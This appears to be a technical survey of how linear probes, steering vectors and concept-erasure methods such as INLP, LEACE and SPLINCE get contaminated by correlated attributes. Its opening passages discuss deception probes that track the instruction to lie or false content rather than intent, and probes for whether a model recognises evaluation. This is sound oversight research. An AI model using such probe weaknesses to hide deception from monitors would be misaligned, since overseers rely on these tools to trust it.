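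*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests whether probes detect lying or only the instruction to lie. The model plays a game in which it reports a value, truthfully or deceptively. The researchers inserted responses that state no value and so could not be lies. Probes on the activations over these responses still separated honest instructions from deceptive ones. High accuracy on honest-versus-deceptive labels can therefore come from the instruction rather than from lying.

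Von Klinski and colleagues re-tested eight published probes. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of fifteen characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same character's system prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue to which answer was true. Many of the probes failed to separate the true answers from the false ones.

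To find out why, they built three sets of examples in which truth runs against another attribute:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, so the true answer contradicts the character.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer to "What is 7+6?" is in round brackets, and a false one is in square brackets.

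Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Marks and Tegmark also found that likelihood was a confound in their statements about cities.

A failure here is good evidence of contamination, but passing is weaker evidence that the probe is clean because, as with conflict AUROC, a probe can respond to the nuisance and still pass if truth affects the ranking more. Von Klinski and colleagues also introduce a new probe that passes all three tests. Its training data include answers that conflict with instructions, which breaks the correlation between truth and compliance.

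The results of the character tests also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if it matches the character's beliefs, because a user sees the same false content either way. If lies were defined by the character's beliefs instead, some of the probes' errors would count as correct readings.

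Deception probes can also miss intent. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, re-tested earlier deception probes on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, and lines the model recites or translates. None of these examples involves an intent to deceive, but the probes often classified them as deceptive. The probes may have been responding to false statements, which usually accompany deception, or to the framing of the prompts.

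### Steering vectors

Correlated examples can contaminate a steering vector in the same way. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, steer image generators by adding a difference of means to the encoded text prompt. In their example, an "age" direction built from prompts such as "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man" makes the person in a picture look more male as well as older.

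Their remedy replaces "woman" and "man" with "person" and averages over only the encoded words "young" and "old" instead of the whole prompt. The resulting images change age with much less change in gender. The evidence is a single illustrative figure, without a measurement of gender across many images. Because the remedy changes two things at once, we also can't tell how much the balanced wording helped by itself. Averaging over fewer words might not be enough to remove gender, since a text encoder can mix information about "woman" into its representation of "young".

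Earlier work on language models had already found that balancing the examples does not remove every unwanted effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors for forty datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each prompt contained two answers, labelled A and B. They computed each vector from the activations at the answer letter, and made each letter the desired answer equally often so that the vector would not just represent "A" or "B".

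In several datasets, the steering vector pushed almost half of the inputs away from the desired answer. Whether the desired answer was labelled A or B often predicted which inputs these were. The vector worked better towards A for some behaviours and towards B for others. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, it usually worked better towards "Yes".

This pattern could arise if the model's own directions for the behaviour and for the letter overlap. Suppose adding the vector favours the desired answer by 1 point and also favours A over B by 1.5 points. The desired answer then gains 2.5 points when it is A and loses 0.5 when it is B. Half of the inputs move the wrong way, but the average effect is still +1. Tan and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and in many datasets the letters explained only part of the variation.

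Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar failure rate on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. They also built a vector for each behaviour from each of seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and an answer. Vectors for the same behaviour but different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples of one type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99, so the differences came from the prompt type rather than from small samples. No prompt type steered clearly better than the others.

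Vectors were more reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed the same way, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. Low agreement or poor separation can warn of an incoherent direction, but neither measure detects a consistent confound. If every pair used to build an age vector contrasts a young woman with an old man, every difference includes the same change in gender. The differences would agree closely and the classes would separate well, partly because of gender.

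### Why a failed probe does not show that a concept is absent

These re-tests can show that a published interpretation was unjustified because the probe or vector responds to something other than its target. They can't establish that the model doesn't represent the target, since a better direction might exist in the same activations. The model's own answers don't reliably indicate whether it represents the target either.

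In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether prompts came from evaluation or deployment. On Devbunova's four cells, the best of 32 model runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It recognised benchmark-format evaluation prompts over 90% of the time but misclassified nearly all the benchmark-format deployment prompts, much as the standard probe had. The debatable labels may explain part of the poor result, since a model has little reason to take the first line of a dialogue for a test.

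They then paraphrased questions from another dataset, which asks models to judge whether they are under their developers' oversight. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A logistic regression trained on activations from the original wording still separated paraphrased held-out evaluation and deployment questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The regression need not be detecting evaluation itself, because paraphrasing preserves a question's subject matter, which could also differ between the two classes.

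A score far below chance can mean that the target is easy to read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* considers truth probes trained only on examples in which the model answers truthfully, so the correct answer always matches the model's answer and the probe may learn either one. If the model later always gives the wrong answer to two-choice questions, a probe that predicts the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.95 will predict the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.05, and reversing its score would recover the truth. In the paper's experiments, probes trained this way still tracked the correct answer at middle layers and reversed only at later ones.

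The researchers recommend training on truthful and deceptive examples together when labels for both exist. They also recommend applying one fixed direction in every context, and refitting a probe for each context, before concluding that the model's representation has changed.

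## What goes wrong when a contaminated direction is removed

Removing a contaminated direction changes the model's activations, so it can damage a classifier that previously worked properly, whereas a contaminated probe gives misleading scores but leaves the model unchanged. Contamination causes problems for both purposes of concept removal: stopping a classifier from using an attribute such as gender, and testing whether a model uses an attribute by removing it and checking whether performance drops.

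### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used removal method called iterative null-space projection, or INLP. For an attribute with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the activations, and scale its weight vector to length one. Call the result w.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (w·x)w. The new activations have no component along w, so the probe gives them all the same score.
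3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and repeat, until no linear probe predicts the attribute better than always guessing its more common value.

The null space of a probe is the set of vectors whose dot product with the probe's weights is zero. Each round projects the activations onto the null space of the latest probe, which removes one dimension from them.

One round of projection is rarely enough, because a probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference between the class means. In the earlier example with shared noise, the classifier's weights were 40 degrees away from the concept's direction. Projecting out those weights would leave 64% (the sine of 40 degrees) of the difference between the class means, which the next probe could use.

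Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using a linear classifier to distinguish words associated with men from those associated with women. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, as they expected, because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can detect. On BiasBios, they trained 300 probes on activations from the language model BERT. The typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

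Many of these rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) finds that a single projection based on the class means hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds do. The paper attributes INLP's further effects to the loss of dimensions rather than to the removal of subtler traces of gender. But a single projection does not solve the problem of correlated labels, because the difference of means also contains the correlated attribute.

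### Projecting out a tilted direction

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender. Let m be an activation's coordinate for the task attribute, profession, and p its coordinate for the removed attribute, gender. The classifier's score is m. Now suppose the gender probe has tilted towards profession, with weights of 2 on p and 1 on m, the same ratio as in the earlier four-point example. Projecting out this direction gives

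m → m − (2p + m)/5 = (4m − 2p)/5

p → p − 2(2p + m)/5 = (p − 2m)/5

Before the projection, the classifier gives a score of 1 to two people with m = 1, one with p = 1 and the other with p = −2. After the projection, it gives them 0.4 and 1.6, so its score now depends on gender, which it previously ignored. Someone with m = 1 and p = 3 gets −0.4 and falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

The projection has not removed gender either. Both new coordinates are multiples of 2m − p, so the activation contains a single number that mixes gender and profession. A second round would delete that number and so remove profession too. Refitting the classifier would not help, because no other coordinate contains separate information about profession.

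If the probe's weight on the task attribute is c times its weight on the removed attribute, removing the probe's direction changes the task coordinate from m to (m − cp)/(1 + c²), where p is the original coordinate on the removed attribute. The classifier then depends on gender, with the opposite sign to the correlation. If most surgeons in the sample are men, the removal lowers a male surgeon's "surgeon" score relative to a female surgeon's.

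The table applies this to a difference-of-means direction in the additive model, where c = 2ρ − 1. It gives the distance from the classifier's boundary after one projection, with m and p each equal to 1 or −1. The distance before the projection was 1.

| Agreement rate ρ | People whose gender matches the correlation | People whose gender goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
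| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

At ρ = 0.9, nine tenths of the examples end up only 12% as far from the boundary as before, so even modest noise will push many of them across it.

### What Theorem 3.2 proves

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 generalises the example. It keeps the assumptions of their Lemma 3.1, under which the two attributes occupy separate blocks of coordinates and a probe for the removed attribute tilts towards the task. The theorem then has three parts:

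- If the probe gives weight to both blocks, the first projection mixes them, and each block afterwards depends on both attributes. Later rounds cannot reverse this, because a projection discards information and has no inverse.
- If the probe gives weight only to the task block, the first projection damages the task block and leaves the removed attribute untouched. Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely.
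- Each new round shortens an activation, provided that the activation has a component along the new probe's direction and this direction is not a combination of earlier ones. After enough rounds, nothing is left.

The last part has little to do with correlation, since projecting out enough arbitrary directions would have the same result. INLP is supposed to stop well before then, when no probe can predict gender better than chance, but correlated labels can prevent it from stopping. If ρ = 0.9 and the activations still encode profession, a probe can predict gender with 90% accuracy just by reading profession. To bring the gender probe down to chance on this sample, INLP must remove profession as well. This would be true even if none of the probes were tilted toward profession.

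*Shielded Representations* (2023) repeats the objection that each projection reduces the number of dimensions the activations span. It proposes using a non-linear probe to change the activations without this loss. But a non-linear probe trained on the same labels can also predict gender from profession.

### Removing an attribute that the classifier ignores

In real models, it is hard to know whether a removal method has removed the right thing. Kumar and colleagues therefore started with classifiers for which they knew what correct removal should do. They trained each one only on examples with the same value of the attribute they would later remove, such as sentence pairs without negation words. Because the attribute could not help with the task, removing it from such a "clean" classifier's activations should leave its predictions unchanged.

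They ran INLP on samples with different agreement rates and kept the task classifier frozen. For each of the three datasets of real text, they used 10,000 examples and took activations from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The fourth dataset contained artificial sentences, which they represented by summing standard word vectors.

| Dataset | Task attribute | Removed attribute | Task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
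| MultiNLI | Contradiction | Negation words | Chance, except at ρ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, except at ρ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race | Below 60%, except at ρ = 0.5 |
| Synthetic | Number words | Sentence length | 50% at every ρ |

The race labels are a proxy, inferred from the language of the tweets and their location.

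On the synthetic data, accuracy collapsed sooner when the agreement rate was higher. It eventually collapsed even at ρ = 0.5, so repeated projection must cause some of the damage there. The real datasets give better evidence that correlation matters, because accuracy did not collapse on the uncorrelated samples.

The MultiNLI test is a severe one for INLP because RoBERTa's fine-tuning examples contained no negation words. A probe for negation therefore relies on contradiction instead, as described earlier, and INLP removes mostly contradiction from the start. The result still counts against INLP, because someone using it would see probe accuracy well above 50% and conclude that there was negation to remove.

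Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy drops can leave a classifier that relies more on sentence length than the original did. Kumar and colleagues tested this stopping rule on the synthetic sentences, where they could change a sentence's length and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. At ρ = 0.8, task accuracy dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25%, more than it had before any removal.

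The probes also got worse: in the early rounds, their spuriousness score (defined earlier) rose close to 1 at every agreement rate, so they got almost every example wrong when the two labels disagreed. One likely reason is that the first projections removed much of the signal for sentence length, leaving later probes little to use besides the task attribute.

Kumar and colleagues could not edit the attribute directly in real text, so they applied the same spuriousness score to the task classifier, comparing its accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples whose labels go against the correlation. On the synthetic data, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct measure. But it does not distinguish reliance on the attribute from general damage to the classifier. If a clean classifier has 90% accuracy on these examples, a classifier that guesses at random gets a score of 0.44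 without using the attribute.

### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal trains the network so that a probe cannot find the attribute, whereas INLP changes the activations after training. The network has a shared encoder with two classifiers on top. One learns the task, and the other, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute to be removed. The encoder learns to produce activations that improve the task classifier's predictions and worsen the adversary's. To worsen the adversary's predictions, the training procedure usually reverses the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder.

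An adversary's failure to recover an attribute doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg, who found that a new classifier of the same design could often still recover the attribute.

Theorem 3.3 goes further by giving conditions under which the adversary's accuracy does not distinguish a clean encoder from a contaminated one. Kumar and colleagues freeze the original activations and add one trainable linear layer that feeds both the task classifier and the adversary. They assume that the task features alone predict the task perfectly, and that the removed attribute's features also predict the task for the examples nearest the clean task classifier's boundary. Under these assumptions, there is a layer that still depends on the removed attribute, gives the task classifier a larger margin than the clean layer does, and leaves the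 adversary with exactly the same accuracy.

The four-point example shows how this happens if the first coordinate is now the task, m, and the second is the removed attribute, p. The points (m, p) are (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, −1) and (−2, 1). A clean layer outputs m, which gives the task classifier a margin of 1. A contaminated layer outputs (2m + p)/√5, which is 1.34 for both positive examples and −1.34 for both negative ones. The contaminated layer therefore has a larger margin, and an adversary that splits either layer's output at zero predicts p with 50% accuracy. But the contaminated output still depends on p. For a new input with m = 1, it is 1.34 if p = 1 and 0.45 if p = −1.

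The second part of the theorem adds two assumptions. First, the labels for the task and the removed attribute must match for the examples nearest the task boundary. Second, at those examples, the removed attribute must predict the task strongly enough compared with how well it predicts its own label at the adversary's boundary. Under these assumptions, the full training objective favours the contaminated layer, so training would move away from the clean solution even if it started there.

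In the proof, the new layer outputs a single number and the adversary cannot choose its threshold. Real adversaries usually see a whole vector, so the experiments matter more here. Kumar and colleagues tried several strengths of adversarial training and kept the one that removed the attribute best. On MultiNLI, it lowered the spuriousness score relative to ordinary training but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on either Twitter dataset. On the synthetic sentences, the score was zero after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training. When they started with a clean MultiNLI classifier, its score began to rise at the seventh iteration.

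On MultiNLI, the accuracy of a probe for negation stopped falling at roughly the agreement rate instead of reaching 50%. Perfect removal would also leave accuracy at that rate, so this result does not show whether the removal succeeded.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and others proposed amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses a concept. They removed the concept from the model's activations with INLP, ran the rest of the model on the edited activations, and compared its performance before and after the removal. If performance dropped, they inferred that the model had been using the concept.

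Kumar and colleagues' experiments contradict this inference. Their clean classifiers lost accuracy after INLP even though they did not use the removed attribute. An analyst using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the MultiNLI classifier used negation, that one Twitter classifier used gender and that the other used race.

Checking which examples get worse may not expose the error. Suppose a classifier uses gender, with a score of m + 0.5p, and a perfect method removes p. Scores fall from 1.5 to 1 for people whose gender matches the correlation and rise from 0.5 to 1 for people whose gender goes against it. Projecting out the tilted direction from before changes the clean classifier's score, m, from 1 to 0.4 for the first group and from 1 to 1.2 for the second. In both cases, the first group moves towards the boundary and the second moves away.

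Comparing the result with the removal of random directions controls for lost dimensions, but not for contamination. Removing 20 random directions from a 768-dimensional activation takes out, on average, less than 3% of the squared length of any given vector. A contaminated probe points partly along the task direction, so projecting it out damages the task far more. We would therefore expect a large difference from the random control whether the model uses the concept or the probe is contaminated.

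The clean-classifier check is more informative. If removing the direction also lowers the accuracy of a classifier trained without the attribute, measured on a sample with the same agreement rate, then a similar drop in the original model is not evidence that the model uses the concept.

### Training probes within one task class

Ravfogel and colleagues had already proposed a variant of INLP that addresses part of the problem. In each round, they train the probe only on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as nurses. Profession is then constant, so it cannot help predict gender. In the additive model, the difference between male and female nurses is exactly the gender vector. The stopping rule also changes, so that the procedure ends when probes can no longer predict gender within each profession, even if they still can across the whole sample.

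Theorem 3.2 could still apply within a class, for example if male surgeons' activations were more strongly "surgeon" than female surgeons'. But the correlation between the labels alone would no longer cause the tilt.

They also refitted the final task layer after removal, unlike Kumar and colleagues in their main experiments. With both precautions, they tested INLP on tweets labelled for sentiment and the author's race, using a network trained on the same correlated sample. The fairness gap below is the difference between the two racial groups in how often the classifier correctly recognised a sentiment.

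| Agreement rate | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Some loss of accuracy is appropriate, because the original classifier's accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84 by using race as the correlation increased. If INLP had removed only that advantage, accuracy should have returned to about 0.76, but it fell to 0.67. So INLP reduced the gap but also seems to have removed sentiment information unrelated to race.

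This damage may come from the network rather than the probes. Training on correlated tweets could have merged race and sentiment into the same features, and then no choice of probing data would separate them. Klein's nuisance-erased probes, from an earlier section, usually lose little accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. Klein also measured the differences within each target class, but used models that had not trained on the correlated sample and removed only two directions.

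### Changing a concept instead of erasing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that the failures occur mostly with erasure, and that researchers can still learn what a model uses by switching an attribute to its other value. They tested both kinds of intervention on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model chooses between "locks" and "lock". They changed whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and tried to preserve the number of the other noun, "keys".

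They measured the results with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two attributes were independent. The probes that guided the interventions were trained on data with the correlations found in ordinary text. Completeness is 1 if the validation probe for the changed attribute has the intended output, which is the opposite value after a switch and complete uncertainty after erasure. Selectivity is 1 if the prediction for the other attribute stays the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

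| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Non-linear switch | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These results are for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE looks for a small set of directions whose removal makes even the best linear probe fail. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries.

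INLP's main weakness here was that it left the subject's number readable, so amnesic probing could also produce false negatives, where a model might perform as well as before because the concept is still there. The low completeness may come partly from the measurement. As Canby and colleagues point out, no real sentence has a subject with no grammatical number, so an erased activation is unlike anything in the validation probes' training data.

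Switching a concept along a contaminated direction still changes the task attribute. With the direction (2, 1), moving an input from p = 1 to p = −1 also moves m from 1 to 0. AlterRep was slightly less selective than INLP.

Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable interventions generally reduced BERT's task accuracy more, which they take as support for their measure. But the subject's number determines the correct verb, so a model with 98.6% accuracy almost certainly uses it, and a reliable intervention should cause a large drop. The experiment therefore does not test for the false positives that Kumar and colleagues found, because such a test would need an attribute that the model ignores.

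## Methods that estimate or protect both attributes at once

INLP projects out the directions of one probe after another. A later method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), uses the class means and needs only one step. LEACE still removes part of the task attribute when the two attributes' labels are correlated, so several newer methods use labels for both.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) starts by defining exactly what it means to remove an attribute. Activations linearly guard an attribute if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The definition covers logistic regression and least squares, since both use convex losses.

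"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that no linear predictor of a label can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation or, equivalently, when the activations have zero covariance with the label. With a convex loss, replacing a predictor's outputs within each class by their average never increases the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its output at the class mean. If the class means are all equal, the averages are all the same constant, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess.

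For an attribute with two values and a mean difference d, a linear map P therefore succeeds exactly when Pd = 0. Many maps do this. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d, where w = Σₓ⁻¹d

Here μ is the mean of all activations and Σₓ is their covariance matrix. LEACE uses a filter w to measure how much of the attribute an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern d. An orthogonal projection uses d for both steps and usually changes the activations more.

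On BERT's activations for BiasBios, LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between its true positive rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap returned to 0.158. Linear guardedness makes the classifier's average score equal for men and women overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

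Amnesic probing also gives different results with LEACE than with INLP. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech, which had eighteen values, from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Where BERT appears to use part of speech therefore depends on the removal method.

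Removing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B with LEACE raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which also equalises the class means but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no effect. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE was higher than that of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that predictor, so the removal probably damaged other information too.

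### What erasure leaves behind

The additive model shows what LEACE does to a correlated task. Let T be occupation, which we want to keep, and N gender, which we want to remove. As before, the labels are balanced and the directions for occupation and gender, u and v, are at right angles. By the same calculation as for occupation, the difference of means for gender is

d = v + (2ρ − 1)u

A linear map P that guards gender must send d to zero, so

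Pv = −(2ρ − 1)Pu

If ρ is not 0.5, either Pu is zero and the occupation signal is gone, or Pu is nonzero and changing only the gender still moves the activation, in the direction opposite to the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, a person's activation after erasure is (T − 0.8N)Pu plus noise.

| Group | Share of the sample | Position along Pu after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 45% | 0.2 |
| Female surgeons | 5% | 1 |
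| Male nurses | 5% | −0.8 |
| Female nurses | 45% | 0 |

Men and women now have the same average position, 0.1, as linear guardedness requires. But male surgeons and female nurses, who started a full step apart in both occupation and gender, now have almost the same position. Among surgeons, the men are 0.8 below the women.

This example also shows a limit of the definition. With very little noise, 90% of the men are at 0.2 and 90% of the women are at 0, so a cut-off at 0.1 could reach 90% accuracy. Logistic regression on the same score would learn only a constant, because the few people at the extremes show the opposite pattern and make the averages for men and women equal.

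He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove the general result without assuming the additive model. If the task label is associated with another attribute and the activations linearly guard that attribute, no linear score can both predict the task label on average and have the same mean for both values of the guarded attribute within each task class. They also prove that if non-linear erasure makes the activations independent of gender but leaves information about occupation, the activations must contain some information about gender once the occupation is known.

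They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to remove was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The activations came from RAD-DINO, a frozen network trained on chest X-rays.

After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. The AUROC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. As expected from the table above, the drop was largest for treated patients. When He and colleagues compared them with patients who had neither a collapsed lung nor a tube, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For untreated patients, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The AUROC of a small neural network fell by just 0.021 overall,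 so most of the information the linear probe lost was still present in a form that linear probes couldn't use.

The tube also remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, where the best classifier's AUROC fell from 0.870 before LEACE to 0.771 after it. Logistic regression fell further, from 0.822 to 0.606, because much of the remaining information was non-linear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. Part of that 0.606 came from applying the erasure to new patients. When He and colleagues fitted and tested LEACE on the same activations, logistic regression scored 0.564 for patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 for those with one. The linear remainder that the theory predicts was present but small.

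Erasure had disrupted the comparison between patients with different diagnoses but left differences between patients with the same diagnosis. A common check would have missed these remaining differences. A classifier given only the erased activations predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone, which could suggest that the activations contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

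### Erasing within each task class

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that computes the mean difference between images with and without a tube separately for patients with a collapsed lung and for the other patients, then removes both differences. In the additive model, both differences equal v, so the map satisfies Pv = 0 and can leave u intact. Ravfogel and colleagues' within-class version of INLP and Klein's nuisance-erased probes use the same idea. TC-LEACE adds the guarantee that, within a task class, no linear predictor of the removed attribute beats a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit it.

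It gives up linear guardedness over the whole sample. If occupation remains readable and is correlated with gender, a probe can still predict gender from it. He and colleagues consider this acceptable when the person receiving the activations is allowed to know the task attribute.

On the X-rays, TC-LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung by 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. Within each diagnosis, the tube was about equally detectable after either method, at 0.767 for TC-LEACE and 0.771 for LEACE. This evidence comes from a single pair of attributes. The training data also contained only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the estimate of that group's 768-coordinate direction is noisy.

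A larger test by He and colleagues used 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image networks. TC-LEACE helped in the third of pairs with the strongest associations and made almost no difference in the others. This fits the theory, since LEACE loses little when the attributes are nearly independent. Across all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of planned tests.

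The regression method that Sahoo and colleagues used for reasoning types did worse on the X-rays. It subtracts the average effect of each example's tube label, which includes the correlated part of the diagnosis. After the subtraction, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. In the additive model, subtracting N·d leaves (T − 0.8N)u at ρ = 0.9. This removes gender from v but adds it to the occupation direction u, where it can be easier to detect if u is longer than v.

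### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the task without giving up linear guardedness. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for a linear map P that satisfies two constraints:

- The map sends the covariance between the activations and the removed attribute to zero.
- The map leaves the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged.

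SPLINCE uses the map that satisfies both constraints while moving the activations least. For binary labels, the first constraint removes the difference of means for gender, and the second preserves the difference of means for occupation. The result is an oblique projection, which moves points along a chosen direction instead of perpendicular to the subspace it projects onto. No such map exists if the two differences are parallel, as they are when the labels always match.

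The second constraint does not avoid the problem derived above, because SPLINCE satisfies Pv = −(2ρ − 1)Pu too. In the additive model, solving the two constraints together gives

Pu = [u + (2ρ − 1)v] / [4ρ(1 − ρ)]

At ρ = 0.9, the divisor is 0.36. After ordinary erasure, the average surgeon and the average nurse differ by only 0.36Pu. SPLINCE enlarges Pu enough to restore the original difference, but the reversed effect of gender grows by the same factor. Changing the gender still moves the activation 0.8 times as far as changing the occupation, in the opposite direction. He et al. reach the same conclusion for SPLINCE in general.

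Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is refitted without a penalty on large weights and its loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same directions, so their predictions can differ only if the classifier stays fixed or is refitted with a penalty. With a penalty, SPLINCE helps because it stretches the activations to make the task signal larger, so the classifier can use that signal with smaller weights.

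Experiments by Holstege and colleagues support this. They used BiasBios biographies, with the task of telling professors from other people, and removed gender from a fine-tuned BERT. They varied the agreement rate from 0.5 to 0.9 in the training data and kept the labels uncorrelated in the test data. With a penalised classifier, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE as the agreement rate rose, in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst of the four groups. The advantage disappeared when they made the penalty very small.

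At an agreement rate of 0.9, LEACE left only 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the activations and the profession. An orthogonal projection left 0.1%, so the profession and gender directions had a cosine above 0.999. The additive model predicts a cosine of only 0.976 at this agreement rate if u and v are at right angles. Fine-tuning BERT on the correlated biographies may have brought its profession and gender directions closer together, in which case any projection that removes gender would leave even less of the profession covariance.

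On all 28 professions, where the correlation with gender is weaker, protecting the task made little difference. Accuracy without refitting was 81.07% for LEACE and 81.11% for SPLINCE, compared with 81.31% before erasure.

SPLINCE matters more for language models, whose final layer usually stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how much more likely the models were to predict "he" than "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score, and "waitress" has a low factual score because the word itself refers to a woman. They aimed to remove the effect of the stereotype score and keep the effect of the factual score. The table shows how much a one-point increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect.

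| Model | Method | Stereotype | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

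SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models, but in both Llama 2 models it made the effect much larger than it was originally. Editing the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, instead of only the last, raised the factual effect to 78.17, about five times its original value. SPLINCE can therefore preserve a covariance and still change the model's behaviour.

After erasure, the stereotype effects are all below 1, so the models slightly favour "she" for stereotypically male professions with the same factual score. The derivation predicts this reversal, but the reversal is small here, and Holstege and colleagues do not test whether the derivation explains it.

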